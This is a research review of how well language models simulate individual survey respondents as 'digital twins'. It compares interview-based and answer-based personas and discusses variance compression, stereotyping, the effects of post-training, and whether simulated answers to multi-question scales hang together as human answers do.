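Researchers can test a digital twin more strictly than a simulated poll, because they can compare each twin's answers with those of a real person. Two large American studies that did this seem to conflict. Park and colleagues found that a model predicted people's survey answers much better from long interviews and earlier answers than from demographics. Peng and colleagues gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and found almost no gain in accuracy over demographics alone.

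### Two hours of interview

In the summer of 2024, Park and colleagues had 1,052 American adults talk to an AI interviewer for about two hours each. The interviewer followed a script from the American Voices Project, an interview study by other researchers, and made up about 80 follow-up questions per person. The script covers topics including childhood, experiences of arrest and thoughts about race. Using someone else's script made it harder to tailor the interview to the test, even unintentionally. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey and a personality test, played economic games and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

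In the revised analysis, from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had to answer exactly as each participant would, using one of five personas: a few demographic facts, a paragraph the participant had written about themselves, their survey answers, their interview transcript, or their survey answers and transcript together. The survey persona always left out the question to be predicted and, for personality, every question about the same trait.

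| | Survey answers correct | Personality: correlation | Personality: average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 59.3% | – | 0.65 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.30 |

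The self-written paragraph did no better than demographics, although short biographies are a popular kind of persona. Only the long interviews and the survey answers clearly improved the predictions, and combining them helped a little more.

The personality test measures the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), each on a scale from 1 to 5. Each correlation is calculated across one person's five traits rather than across people, so the errors are more informative than the correlations. Given only demographics, the model achieved a correlation of 0.73, but its average error was the same as if it had predicted the sample average for everyone.

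Some of the gain from interviews comes from the model finding facts in them rather than predicting opinions. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and give some basis for inferring another four in ten. For example, one question is whether the participant has a supervisor at work, and a participant who mentions being a student probably doesn't. Interviews worked better than survey answers for questions about background and work, but worse for questions about attitudes.

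The model also had a slight advantage because participants gave the survey answers used in its persona in the same session as the answers it had to predict. When Park and colleagues scored the simulations against answers from two weeks later, the combined persona's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7%. The lower figure is arguably fairer to compare with the test-retest agreement of 79.5%, which also spans two weeks.

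The first version of the study, from 2024, became known for a figure of 85%. To calculate it, Park and colleagues divided the accuracy of the interview simulations, which ran on GPT-4o at the time, by the participants' test-retest agreement. The revised paper instead reports the raw accuracy and the test-retest agreement side by side. The same calculation on the revised results gives 87%, compared with 75% for the modal baseline.

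### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues tested digital twins on questions that social scientists might want to ask them. They designed 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods, online privacy and misinformation, and registered all 164 outcomes in advance. The 1,784 participants had already answered the questions in Twin-2K-500. GPT-4.1 received each participant's earlier answers, followed by the same version of the new questionnaire that the participant had completed.

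| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The accuracy measure here includes partial credit for near misses, so it isn't comparable with the percentages in Park and colleagues' study. The difference of 0.002 between the last two rows could be due to chance. The correlation rose, so the extra information helped the model rank people correctly, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in people's answers.

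Even that figure slightly overstates how well the twins predict differences between people. The model with no personal information couldn't tell participants apart, but it still had a correlation of 0.080 because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model responded to the differences in wording. Some of the twins' correlation probably comes from the same effect.

The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information (an average difference of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they represented (0.252).

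Correlations were higher for outcomes involving thinking skills, technology, conflict or personality, and lower for politics and for questions where one answer makes a better impression than the others. The twins seemed to give that answer too often.

### Why the results differ

In both studies, demographic personas were barely better than no personal information. The studies differ on how much a richer persona adds.

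Most of the disagreement probably comes from how closely the persona relates to the questions. Park and colleagues' survey persona contained answers to other questions from the same survey. For example, when the model had to predict someone's view of sex before marriage, the persona included that person's view of sex between teenagers. Peng and colleagues' twins were based mostly on personality and ability tests, and had to predict things like whether someone would share a particular news article.

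A comparison with a conventional statistical method supports this explanation. Peng and colleagues trained gradient-boosted decision trees on the same 500 answers and on up to 650 participants' responses to the outcome being predicted, but the correlation stayed below 0.29. The answers in the persona therefore contain little information about these outcomes, and a better language model might not predict them much better. Park and colleagues similarly found that richer personas didn't improve predictions of choices in economic games.

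HugAgent, a test by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, varied how closely the questions related to the personas while keeping the people the same. According to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), the researchers interviewed 54 participants about subjects such as universal healthcare, public surveillance and denser housing. The best model was right about participants' current beliefs 77.6% of the time, but about their answers to new hypothetical situations only 68.6% of the time. When participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 85.7% of the time.

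The interviews still helped with the new situations, raising GPT-4o's accuracy from 39.8% to 63.1%. GPT-4o had particular trouble predicting whether someone would change their mind at all. On healthcare, it got this right only 49% of the time, but when it predicted a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. The sample is small, but these results suggest that what people think now is only a partial guide to what they would think if circumstances changed.

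Some of the remaining difference arises because the two studies calculate correlations differently. Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier study's high correlations are calculated across the questions one person answers, whereas theirs are calculated across people. In the revision, Park and colleagues added polychoric correlations, which treat ordered answers as rough measurements of an underlying attitude. Researchers normally compute these across people, one question at a time. The correlation was 0.64 for the combined persona and 0.76 for participants' own answers two weeks apart. Polychoric correlations tend to be higher than ordinary ones, but probably not by enough to explain the difference between 0.64 and 0.20.

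The choice of model seems to matter less. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on Twin-2K-500. None did better overall than plain GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, which reached a correlation of 0.232. In Park and colleagues' study, the much smaller Qwen 3.5 27B got 69.0% of survey answers right with the combined persona, less than four points below Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 is newer than any model in the mega-study. Running it on the mega-study's public data would help separate the model's effect from that of the questions.

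### Criticisms and replies

Peng and colleagues' main objections to the 2024 version of the interview study were that outsiders couldn't examine the data or tell how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions used as the test.

Park and colleagues have dealt with part of the second objection. They had GPT-4.1 compare all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions, checked the matches by hand, and removed 27 of the 177 survey questions from the test. One of these was whether the participant's mother had worked for pay while they were growing up, which the interviewer had also asked. This removes duplicates but leaves closely related questions in the test. Arguably they should stay, because a twin is meant to use related information, but the results then apply to questions related to the persona.

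Academic researchers can now apply for access to the participants' survey answers and the simulated answers, but the interview transcripts remain private. Other teams can therefore check the scoring, but they can't rerun the interview simulations with a different model.

Peng and colleagues also warned that models may have been trained on well-known surveys and experiments. This is a more serious problem for predicting a population's overall answers than for predicting one person's. A model's training data may include how Americans as a whole answer the General Social Survey, but it is unlikely to include these participants' individual answers, which aren't public.

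In response to the mega-study, Park and colleagues checked whether their simulations matched the model's generic answers more often than the participants' answers. With demographic personas, the simulations matched the generic answers 75% of the time and the participants' answers 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, they matched the generic answers only 64% of the time and the participants' answers 73% of the time. A rich persona can therefore make a model depart from its default answers, at least when the questions are close enough to what the persona contains.

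Three researchers on Park and colleagues' study have since co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour. A fourth holds shares in it, and a fifth co-founded another simulation company. The team designed the study and collected the data before either company existed, but made the revisions afterwards. Columbia Business School's AI in Business Initiative partly funded the mega-study, according to the news release in Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

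### How much does the model need to know?

Long personas contain a lot of redundant information. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey questions fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and the personality correlation from 0.83 to 0.80. The remaining fifth preserved about three quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. A 24-minute interview might not do as well, because a random fifth of a two-hour interview still touches on most of its topics.

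The participants' way of speaking added little. Accuracy was 68.7% when the transcript was reduced to a list of facts. Peng and colleagues also shortened their personas to about a tenth of the original length by replacing individual answers with summaries, such as a person's percentile on a personality trait, and the twins performed about as well as before.

More information can even make predictions worse. Huxiu reports that in the HugAgent tests, Qwen 2.5 32B's accuracy on new situations fell from 61.8% to 59.0% as the researchers added interview rounds. The drop is small and comes from one older model, so it may not apply to others. But together these results suggest that a persona's relevance to the question matters more than its length. Park and colleagues, who paid each participant $60 for the first session, say an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth the cost if the questions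 were about exercise.

### Whose answers are easiest to predict?

Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. A company using twins would therefore get worse information about poorer customers than about richer ones.

Park and colleagues found that rich personas reduced some of these differences. With demographic personas, accuracy on the survey questions differed by 6.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups. With personas built from interviews and survey answers, the gap was 2.7 points. The participants' own consistency over two weeks differed by 3.5 points between education groups, so at least some of the gap may exist because certain groups give less stable answers, which no model could predict perfectly. For religious attendance,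 however, the gap grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points with the rich personas.

### Language models against simple predictors

Chen and colleagues compared four models, each given demographic personas, with several conventional methods. The main conventional method was a lookup table, which predicts an American's answer by finding people in a separate half of the survey data with the same degree, race, sex and political views, and taking their most common answer. If fewer than 20 people match, it matches on degree and race only, and if there are still too few, it uses everyone.

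On the General Social Survey, the lookup table got 58.9% of answers right. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, got 58.3%. Logistic regression, which estimates how each demographic fact changes the odds of an answer, got 62.2%. The best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tied with the lookup table. On the World Values Survey, the lookup table got 38.8% right, and the language models scored 11 to 22 percentage points lower.

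The World Values Survey gap looks smaller when near misses count. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6's single answers were off by 1.84 scale points and the lookup table's by 1.74. Many of the questions have ten-point scales, and a method given thousands of answers can learn the exact numbers people in a country tend to choose.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a language model adds nothing to what demographics already reveal about a person. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the demographic lookup table learned from human answers to the same question it was predicting, while the language models were given no such answers. The models were also limited to 100 tokens per reply, which left no room for long reasoning.

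In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in Mandarin with a richer persona. They used a telephone survey of 1,206 people conducted after Taiwan's 2024 elections. The models were given five demographic facts about each person and that person's answers to 28 questions, and predicted the person's answers to 14 others. The prompt also included the distribution of answers in the population, from which the models could infer the most common answers fairly well.

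Qwen 3.5 27B did best of the three models, predicting 52.1% of answers correctly. The modal baseline reached 46.6%, and logistic regression on demographics alone reached 47.0%. A random forest that used both demographics and the 28 answers, and was trained on about 960 other respondents, reached 58.3%.

The language models did best on questions where party loyalty determines the answer. They averaged 67% on which party would do most to improve welfare, about the same as the random forest. They did worst when asked to place a person on a scale from 0 (independence from China) to 10 (unification), averaging 23% while the random forest got 56%. Ku and colleagues suggest that this position is hard to predict from other answers, and that safety training may make models cautious about the subject. The random forest's score is evidence against the first explanation. The evidence for the second is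 mixed, since removing the models' tendency to refuse requests made one model better at this question and another worse. The models may simply not have known how Taiwanese people use the numbers on that scale.

The next table compares the two approaches given roughly the same information about a person. The entry for Park and colleagues uses the survey persona because their decision trees couldn't take interviews as input.

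| | Information about the person | Best language model | Best statistical method reported here |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, Chen and colleagues | Demographics | 58.9% | 62.2% |
| World Values Survey, Chen and colleagues | Demographics | 27.7% | 38.8% |
| Taiwanese election survey, Ku and colleagues | Demographics and 28 answers | 52.1% | 58.3% |
| General Social Survey, Park and colleagues | Other survey answers | 69.3% | 72.6% |

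The statistical method predicted better than the language model in every comparison. Peng and colleagues estimated how much human data the method needs to match the model's "digital twins", which simulate individual people. Decision trees matched the twins on correlation when trained on about 180 participants, and on accuracy when trained on about 75.

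## Why are simulated answers too uniform and too stereotyped?

Simulated answers usually vary less than human ones (variance compression), and they follow the typical view of a person's group more closely than the person does (stereotyping). A model can make both errors by giving each respondent the answer that best fits their description, which can leave too little difference between individuals and too much between groups.

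### How one guess produces both errors

Suppose two equally large groups answer a question. Their average answers are 3 and 4, and the standard deviation within each group is 1. The variance of all the answers is the variance within the groups plus the variance between them. Each group's average is 0.5 away from the overall average of 3.5, so

total variance = 1² + 0.5² = 1.25

and the overall standard deviation is √1.25, or 1.12. The squared correlation between answer and group is the share of the variance that lies between the groups. That is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, so the correlation is 0.45.

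If a model gives every member their group's average, both group averages are exactly right, but the variation within groups disappears. The overall standard deviation falls to 0.5, and the correlation between group and answer rises to 1.

| | Group averages | Standard deviation within groups | Overall standard deviation | Correlation with group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 and 4 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.45 |
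| Everyone gets the group average | 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Everyone gets the group average, gap doubled | 2.5 and 4.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| All differences halved | 3.25 and 3.75 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

The two errors can also occur separately. Halving every difference makes the answers too uniform without stereotyping anyone. Doubling the gap between the groups instead brings the overall spread close to the human value, but all of that spread comes from stereotyped group differences. A realistic overall spread is therefore weak evidence that a simulation is realistic.

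### How large the errors are

In Peng and colleagues' mega-study, the digital twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, although each persona contained 500 of the person's earlier answers. In the same study, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.132 of the scale from those of twins given only demographics, and by 0.252 from those of the real people. Part of the difference between these two figures is unavoidable, because human answers contain some randomness that no model can predict, and the two kinds of twin share a model and demographic facts.

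In Park and colleagues' interview study, richer personas made simulated answers more varied and less stereotyped. Answers simulated from demographics had 0.70 times the standard deviation of human answers, and those simulated from interviews and survey answers had 0.87 times. Park and colleagues also tested whether each simulation agreed more often with the person it simulated or with a simulation given only that person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations based on a self-written paragraph agreed more often with the demographic simulation, by 15.6 percentage points. Those based on interviews and survey answers agreed more often with the person, but by only 3.6 points.

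Chen and colleagues measured stereotyping as the share of variation in answers that a single demographic fact explains. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in simulated answers. Answers from the larger models were at least as stereotyped as those from the smallest one. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, a team using simulated respondents to decide which segment of the population to target would see the gaps between segments exaggerated two- to fourfold and would choose the wrong segment in 50% to 72% of cases.

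*Answering the persona, not the person* separates the two errors. It matched 14,000 simulated respondents to real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts: the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances, and how important they considered each of 21 values, such as tradition or equal treatment. Two models answered 15 attitude questions. In the table, the variance of the human answers to each question is set to 1.

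| | Variance predicted by the persona | Remaining variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

Gemini's answers varied almost as much as people's, but mostly because it stereotyped the personas. On the question of whether most people can be trusted, the variation in Gemini's answers that the persona predicted was larger than all the variation in human answers. GPT-5-mini also stereotyped, but its answers were much more uniform than Gemini's.

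### Do personas contain too little information?

The simplest explanation is that a persona leaves out most of what makes people differ, so the model can only guess. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average answer of people who fit the description, and these averages vary less than individual people's answers. If this is the cause, conventional statistical methods should also produce answers that vary too little.

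Conventional statistical models that predict people's answers from facts about them also produce answers that vary too little. In Ku and colleagues' Taiwanese election survey, logistic regression on five demographic facts produced answers with 0.38 times the human standard deviation. A random forest that also used 28 earlier answers produced 0.72 times, and language models given the same facts as the forest produced 0.67 to 0.85 times. Ku and colleagues therefore conclude that the problem isn't specific to language models. For World Values Survey personas of about 60 words, Ziaei estimated that an ideal predictor of this kind would have only 0.31 times the human standard deviation. Most of the language models had about twice that.

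If this explanation is right, richer personas should increase both the spread and the accuracy, as they did for Park and colleagues. But it can't explain the exaggerated differences between personas. A predictor that gave everyone the true average for their profile would have no remaining variance in the European table, but its predicted variance would be about the same as the human figure of 0.192. A method that found more complicated patterns might raise the human figure somewhat, though probably not to the two models' 0.468 and 0.617.

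Thin personas also can't explain why simulated answers vary less than the personas would justify. For Nigeria, the answers from Ziaei's most accurate model, which had extra training on World Values Survey answers, had 0.11 times the standard deviation of human answers. An ideal predictor using the same personas would have produced answers with 0.31 times the human standard deviation.

### Do models treat each stated fact as decisive?

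Models could exaggerate the differences between personas because they give too much weight to what the prompt mentions. If so, the facts that sound most relevant to the question should have the most influence, whether or not they predict people's answers well.

*Answering the persona, not the person* found that values obviously related to a question accounted for more of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers than in people's. On whether the government should reduce income differences, the importance a person gave to equal treatment accounted for 14% of the predictable variation in human answers and 67% in GPT-5-mini's. On personal responsibility for climate change, caring for nature accounted for 25% in people's answers and 62% in GPT-5-mini's. Country has no obvious connection to most of the questions, but it is one of the better predictors of people's answers. Averaged over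 all 15 questions, it accounted for 32% of the predictable variation in people's answers but only 9% in GPT-5-mini's.

A follow-up test removed the three most influential facts for each question from 1,000 of the personas. The variation in GPT-5-mini's answers that the persona explained fell by about half, and the model made up for little of the loss by using the remaining facts. This shows that a few facts account for much of the persona's influence, but not that the model overweights them, since an ideal predictor would also lose variation without its best clues. The mismatch between the facts that influence the model's answers and those that matter in human data is better evidence of overweighting. However, the values always came last in the persona, directly before the question, which may have increased their influence and could also explain the mismatch.

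### What post-training changes

Researchers can isolate the effect of post-training by giving a model the same personas before and after it. When Ziaei did this with Llama 3.1 70B, the first stage of post-training removed about half the spread of the model's answers. The personas hadn't changed, so a lack of information in them can't explain the drop. The loss also varied by country. Before post-training, the ratio of the model's standard deviation to the human one was about the same for five Western countries (1.21) and seven others (1.22). After the first stage, it was 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others.

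The base model's answers were more spread out, but they matched individuals' answers less closely. They were off by an average of 1.12 scale points, compared with 0.93 after the first stage, so some of the variation was evidently noise.

Post-training also seems to increase stereotyping. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured how much answers differed between six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. In three base models, the simulated groups differed about 70% as much as the real groups. In the post-trained versions, they differed about twice as much as the real groups. But the base models continued an interview in which the participant had already said "I am a Democrat", while the post-trained models had to write the answer of a person with that attribute. The second prompt may invite more stereotypes.

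*SimBench* attributes the loss of variety to the goal of preference training, in which a model learns from human ratings of its answers. The usual method rewards highly rated answers and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Its mathematical solution is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets how strongly the model is held to its starting point. Suppose a model begins with a 60 to 40 split between two answers. If the first earns a reward that is higher by β, its odds rise by a factor of 2.7 and the split becomes 80 to 20. With a difference of 2β, it becomes 92 to 8. Even a mild preference among raters can therefore remove most of the disagreement that the model learned from its training text.

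But in Ziaei's test, the spread had already collapsed by the end of the first stage, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Preference training then raised the ratio slightly, from 0.59 to 0.64. Examples that show one good answer to each request may be enough to teach a model to settle on one answer.

The amount of compression also varies among post-trained models. Park and colleagues found little compression when they gave GPT-4o demographic personas, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 had a ratio of 0.70. But Ziaei measured a ratio of 0.58 for GPT-4o on the World Values Survey. Compression evidently depends on the questions and the prompt as well as the model.

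### Do models describe groups as outsiders see them?

Another possible cause is the text that models learn from. People writing online rarely state their race, gender or disability. When they do mention an identity, they are often describing a group they may not belong to. A model told to answer as a blind person might therefore draw on what sighted people write about blindness.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this idea with 3,200 human participants, 16 American identities and nine open-ended questions. The researchers collected answers from members of each group and from people outside it who imitated them. Four models from 2023 wrote 100 answers to each question for each identity. On nearly every measure, the models' answers were less diverse than those of the group's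 own members. When the researchers placed the answers on a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three points.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the simulated answers were closer to those of a group's own members or to those of outsiders imitating them, using six measures for each of the four models. On what it is like to live in America with a given identity, the answers of simulated White people were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, simulating a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The effect was less consistent for many other groups, and it didn't appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

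Replacing an identity label with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" usually brought the answers of simulated Black men and women closer to how real Black men and women described themselves. This supports the explanation, because online text more often includes its author's name than a statement of the author's race. The same change improved the answers of simulated White people less.

Training text does not seem to be the whole cause. Base models learn from the same text, so they should exaggerate group differences too, but Grief-Albert and colleagues' base models understated them. A model that had simply absorbed human stereotypes should also make the same exaggerations as people, who exaggerate real group differences when they think about what others believe. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' stereotypes instead lost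 their connection to the human data.

Training text may therefore supply much of the content of the stereotypes, while post-training makes models apply them more strongly. Safety training doesn't seem necessary to make answers too uniform, though. One of Wang and colleagues' four models learned from examples with the moralising answers removed, and its answers were also less diverse than people's.

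### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

Raising the temperature looks like an obvious remedy. But it makes each simulated respondent less consistent and doesn't give respondents different views.

In the two-group example, suppose each simulated member's answer is the group's average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The overall standard deviation then returns to 1.12 and the correlation with group to 0.45, both of which match the human values. But the noise is drawn separately for each answer, so a simulated member who is unusually favourable to one tax for their group is no more likely than other members to favour a similar tax, and may give a different answer if asked again. Real people's differences from their group are partly stable and affect their answers to related questions.

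Raising the temperature often fails to restore even the overall spread. When Ziaei raised it from 0 to 1 in two models trained on survey answers, only 3.7% of answers changed in one model and 7.1% in the other. The standard deviation of the models' answers rose from 0.50 to 0.51 times the human standard deviation in one model and from 0.62 to 0.65 times in the other. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, where it began to write nonsense, but its answers were still less diverse than human ones on three of four measures.

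Asking the model the same question several times doesn't recover the missing variation either. *Answering the persona, not the person* put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas. The variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the persona leaves unexplained.

Changing the instructions has had mixed results. Ziaei told GPT-4o to answer as one randomly drawn person who fits the profile, not as the most typical one, and the ratio rose only from 0.61 to 0.68. Doudkin tried a similar instruction on a list of life events, and it didn't change how many options no simulated respondent chose. In Moon and colleagues' study of noodle purchases, asking for reasoning moved the simulated distributions further from the human ones.

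Ziaei also had GPT-4o state a distribution of answers for each persona, then drew one answer from it. This raised the ratio to 1.34, which is too high. On the importance of family, where people largely agree, the simulated answers varied twice as much as the human ones. The share of exact matches fell from 51% to 40%. This drop doesn't by itself show that the simulation got worse, because even drawing answers at random in the correct proportions matches fewer people than always giving the most common answer.

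### Socially desirable answers and political lean

When a model gives everyone the same answer, it is often the one that makes the best impression. The World Values Survey asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10. Ziaei's most accurate model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, and GPT-4o's answers didn't vary either. The average human answer was 3.4 in Kenya and 2.2 in Nigeria. Both models still matched 79% of individual answers because most people do choose 1, but these simulations can't show who finds domestic violence acceptable.

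In the European study, the average simulated answer was about half a human standard deviation from the average human answer. Both models overstated people's interest in politics, sense of responsibility for the climate and support for redistribution, and understated how much people value obedience in children. About 20% of people said they were not at all interested in politics, compared with 0.1% of simulated respondents. But GPT-5-mini overstated how much people trust one another and how favourably they view the effects of immigration, while Gemini understated both.

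Some leanings are hard to place on a political scale. Peng and colleagues' twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. A technology company testing a new product on such twins could get an overly favourable response.

Earlier work found that post-trained models lean left by default, but recent simulations show little overall partisan bias. Park and colleagues examined 92 survey questions on which people's answers correlate with their ideology. On average, Claude Opus 5.5's answers were too liberal by 0.03 standard deviations with demographic personas and too conservative by 0.01 with personas based on interviews and survey answers. These personas gave the model direct or indirect evidence of each person's politics,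 so the result is weak evidence of its default opinions.

The average lean can also be near zero because opposite errors cancel out, with simulated liberals too liberal and simulated conservatives too conservative. Park and colleagues' results suggest that this happened to some extent. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among the participants, but 0.57 in the simulations based on demographics and 0.38 in those based on interviews and survey answers.

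## Do simulated answers to a scale hang together as human answers do?

Most of the errors described so far can be seen in the answers to a single question. But researchers often measure an attitude with a set of questions and then study how it relates to other attitudes. For this to work with simulated respondents, each one's answers must be related to one another as a real person's are.

### What makes several questions a scale

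Suppose a survey asks employees whether they feel energetic at work, whether their job inspires them and whether they get absorbed in what they do. Adding up the three answers gives a sensible measure of work engagement only if people who agree more with one statement also tend to agree more with the others. The usual test is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability. For k questions,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

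If the answers are unrelated, the variance of the total is simply the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is 0. If they are positively correlated, high answers pile up in the same people, so the totals spread out and alpha rises. This is how it works for three questions that each have a variance of 1:

| Correlation between each pair of questions | Variance of the total | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
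| 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 8.4 | 0.96 |

Researchers often treat 0.7 as the minimum acceptable value. When a scale includes statements worded in the opposite direction, such as "I usually resist new ideas", they first reverse the scores for those answers.

Researchers use factor analysis to find out whether the questions measure one thing or several, which alpha doesn't show. They look for a few underlying dimensions (factors) that could explain the correlations between answers. Each question's loading on a factor shows how closely its answers follow that factor. Tucker's φ compares the loadings in two samples and is 1 when their patterns are identical.

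A scale should also measure the same thing in different groups, a property called measurement invariance. At the first level of invariance, the same questions belong to the same factors in each group. At the second, the loadings, which measure how strongly each question is related to its factor, are also equal. At the third, people with the same underlying attitude also give the same average answer to each question, whichever group they are in. Researchers can compare the groups' average attitudes only if the scale reaches this third level.

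### Right on each question, wrong on the pair

A simulation can match the distribution of answers to every question and still get the relationships between answers wrong. In this invented example, half of the people are satisfied with their lives and half are happy, and both simulations match both figures exactly.

| | Satisfied and happy | Satisfied only | Happy only | Neither | Correlation | Alpha |
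|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Simulation A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Simulation B | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

Some simulations answer each question separately, so their respondents have no consistent outlook. Others produce respondents who are too consistent, for example with nobody who is satisfied but unhappy.

Matching human answers to single questions more closely doesn't necessarily improve the match on correlations between questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, answer 193 World Values Survey questions as ten different groups. Training on the groups' Reddit posts gave better answer distributions, while persona prompts gave slightly better correlations between questions. Neither method came close to the human correlations. The correlations were between the average answers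 of only ten groups, though, so they don't show whether individual respondents were coherent.

### ChatGPT and the feeling thermometers

In an early and influential test, published in 2024, political scientists used GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, to simulate 7,530 participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. They wrote a persona for each participant that listed age, race, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. The model then rated groups such as Muslims, immigrants and Republicans on a feeling thermometer. The researchers simulated each participant 30 times, which produced 3.6 million ratings.

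The average simulated ratings were all within one standard deviation of the human averages, a lenient standard, and ranked the groups in nearly the same order. But the simulated ratings varied less than the human ones, especially for racial and religious groups, and simulated partisans were more hostile to the other side than real partisans were.

The researchers then used regression, as a political scientist would, to predict each rating from the person's characteristics, once with the human ratings and once with the simulated ones. Of the coefficients, 48% differed significantly between the two regressions, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. About 15% of all the coefficients would therefore have misled a researcher about the direction of a relationship. The coefficients for ideology were the most accurate. Those for party were too large, and those for most other characteristics were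 much worse.

The simulated ratings would also have been a poor guide to planning a survey. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether the gap between partisans' feelings about their own party and the other one has grown since 2012. Based on the simulated data, 33 partisans would be enough for a 99% chance of detecting the change, compared with roughly 300 based on the human data. The simulated number is lower because the change was larger in the simulation (12.5 points instead of 7.8) and the standard deviation was half as large.

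Later models still have trouble relating answers to people's characteristics. Da Silva and colleagues tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Even those that produced group differences as large as the human ones usually assigned them to the wrong groups.

### Two audits with a full questionnaire

The most thorough tests of scales use a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees from the spring of 2020. Its 68 questions form four scales, each with three subscales, that measure work performance, attitudes to change, engagement with work and engagement with change at work. *Plausible but Not Valid* gave 37 models eleven facts about each of 100 employees, such as their age, position and sector, and had them fill in the questionnaire in Lithuanian. In a second audit, *Probable but Not Valid*, the same researchers (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 47 text-generating models, most of them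 from the first audit, and 14 "decision models", a new kind of model that returns a probability for each point of a rating scale instead of writing an answer.

| | All 263 people | The same 100 people | Text-generating models, median | Decision models, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between questions | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Share of variance on the largest dimension | 28% | 33% | 49% | 37% |
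| Alpha of the subscales | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Match with the human factors (Tucker's φ) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The figures for decision models use their average predicted answer, rounded to the nearest option.

**Factors.** The text-generating models' answers were too closely related across subscales. In the first audit, 67% of subscale pairs were too strongly related to count as separate by a common rule, compared with 33% among people. The models did group the work performance questions sensibly. Tucker's φ, which measures how similar two sets of factor loadings are, averaged 0.83 on that scale, compared with 0.37 when the researchers shuffled the question labels. On the work engagement scale it averaged 0.86, but shuffled labels gave 0.76, and 10 of the 37 models did no better than chance. Shuffling the labels barely changes φ when every question follows the same general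 dimension, so a high φ can be almost no evidence that a model groups the questions correctly.

Many studies test for mediation, which means that one attitude affects an outcome through another. Among the employees, people whose attitudes to change were one standard deviation more positive were 0.42 standard deviations more engaged. With attitudes to change held constant, each standard deviation of engagement went with 0.39 more in self-rated performance. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.16. In the first audit, 36 of the 37 models got the direction of this effect right, but its median size across models was 0.42. People showed no significant indirect effect on seven other paths. The typical model produced a significant effect on two of these, and one model did so on six. A researcher looking for new causal explanations in simulated data would therefore find some that don't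 exist in people.

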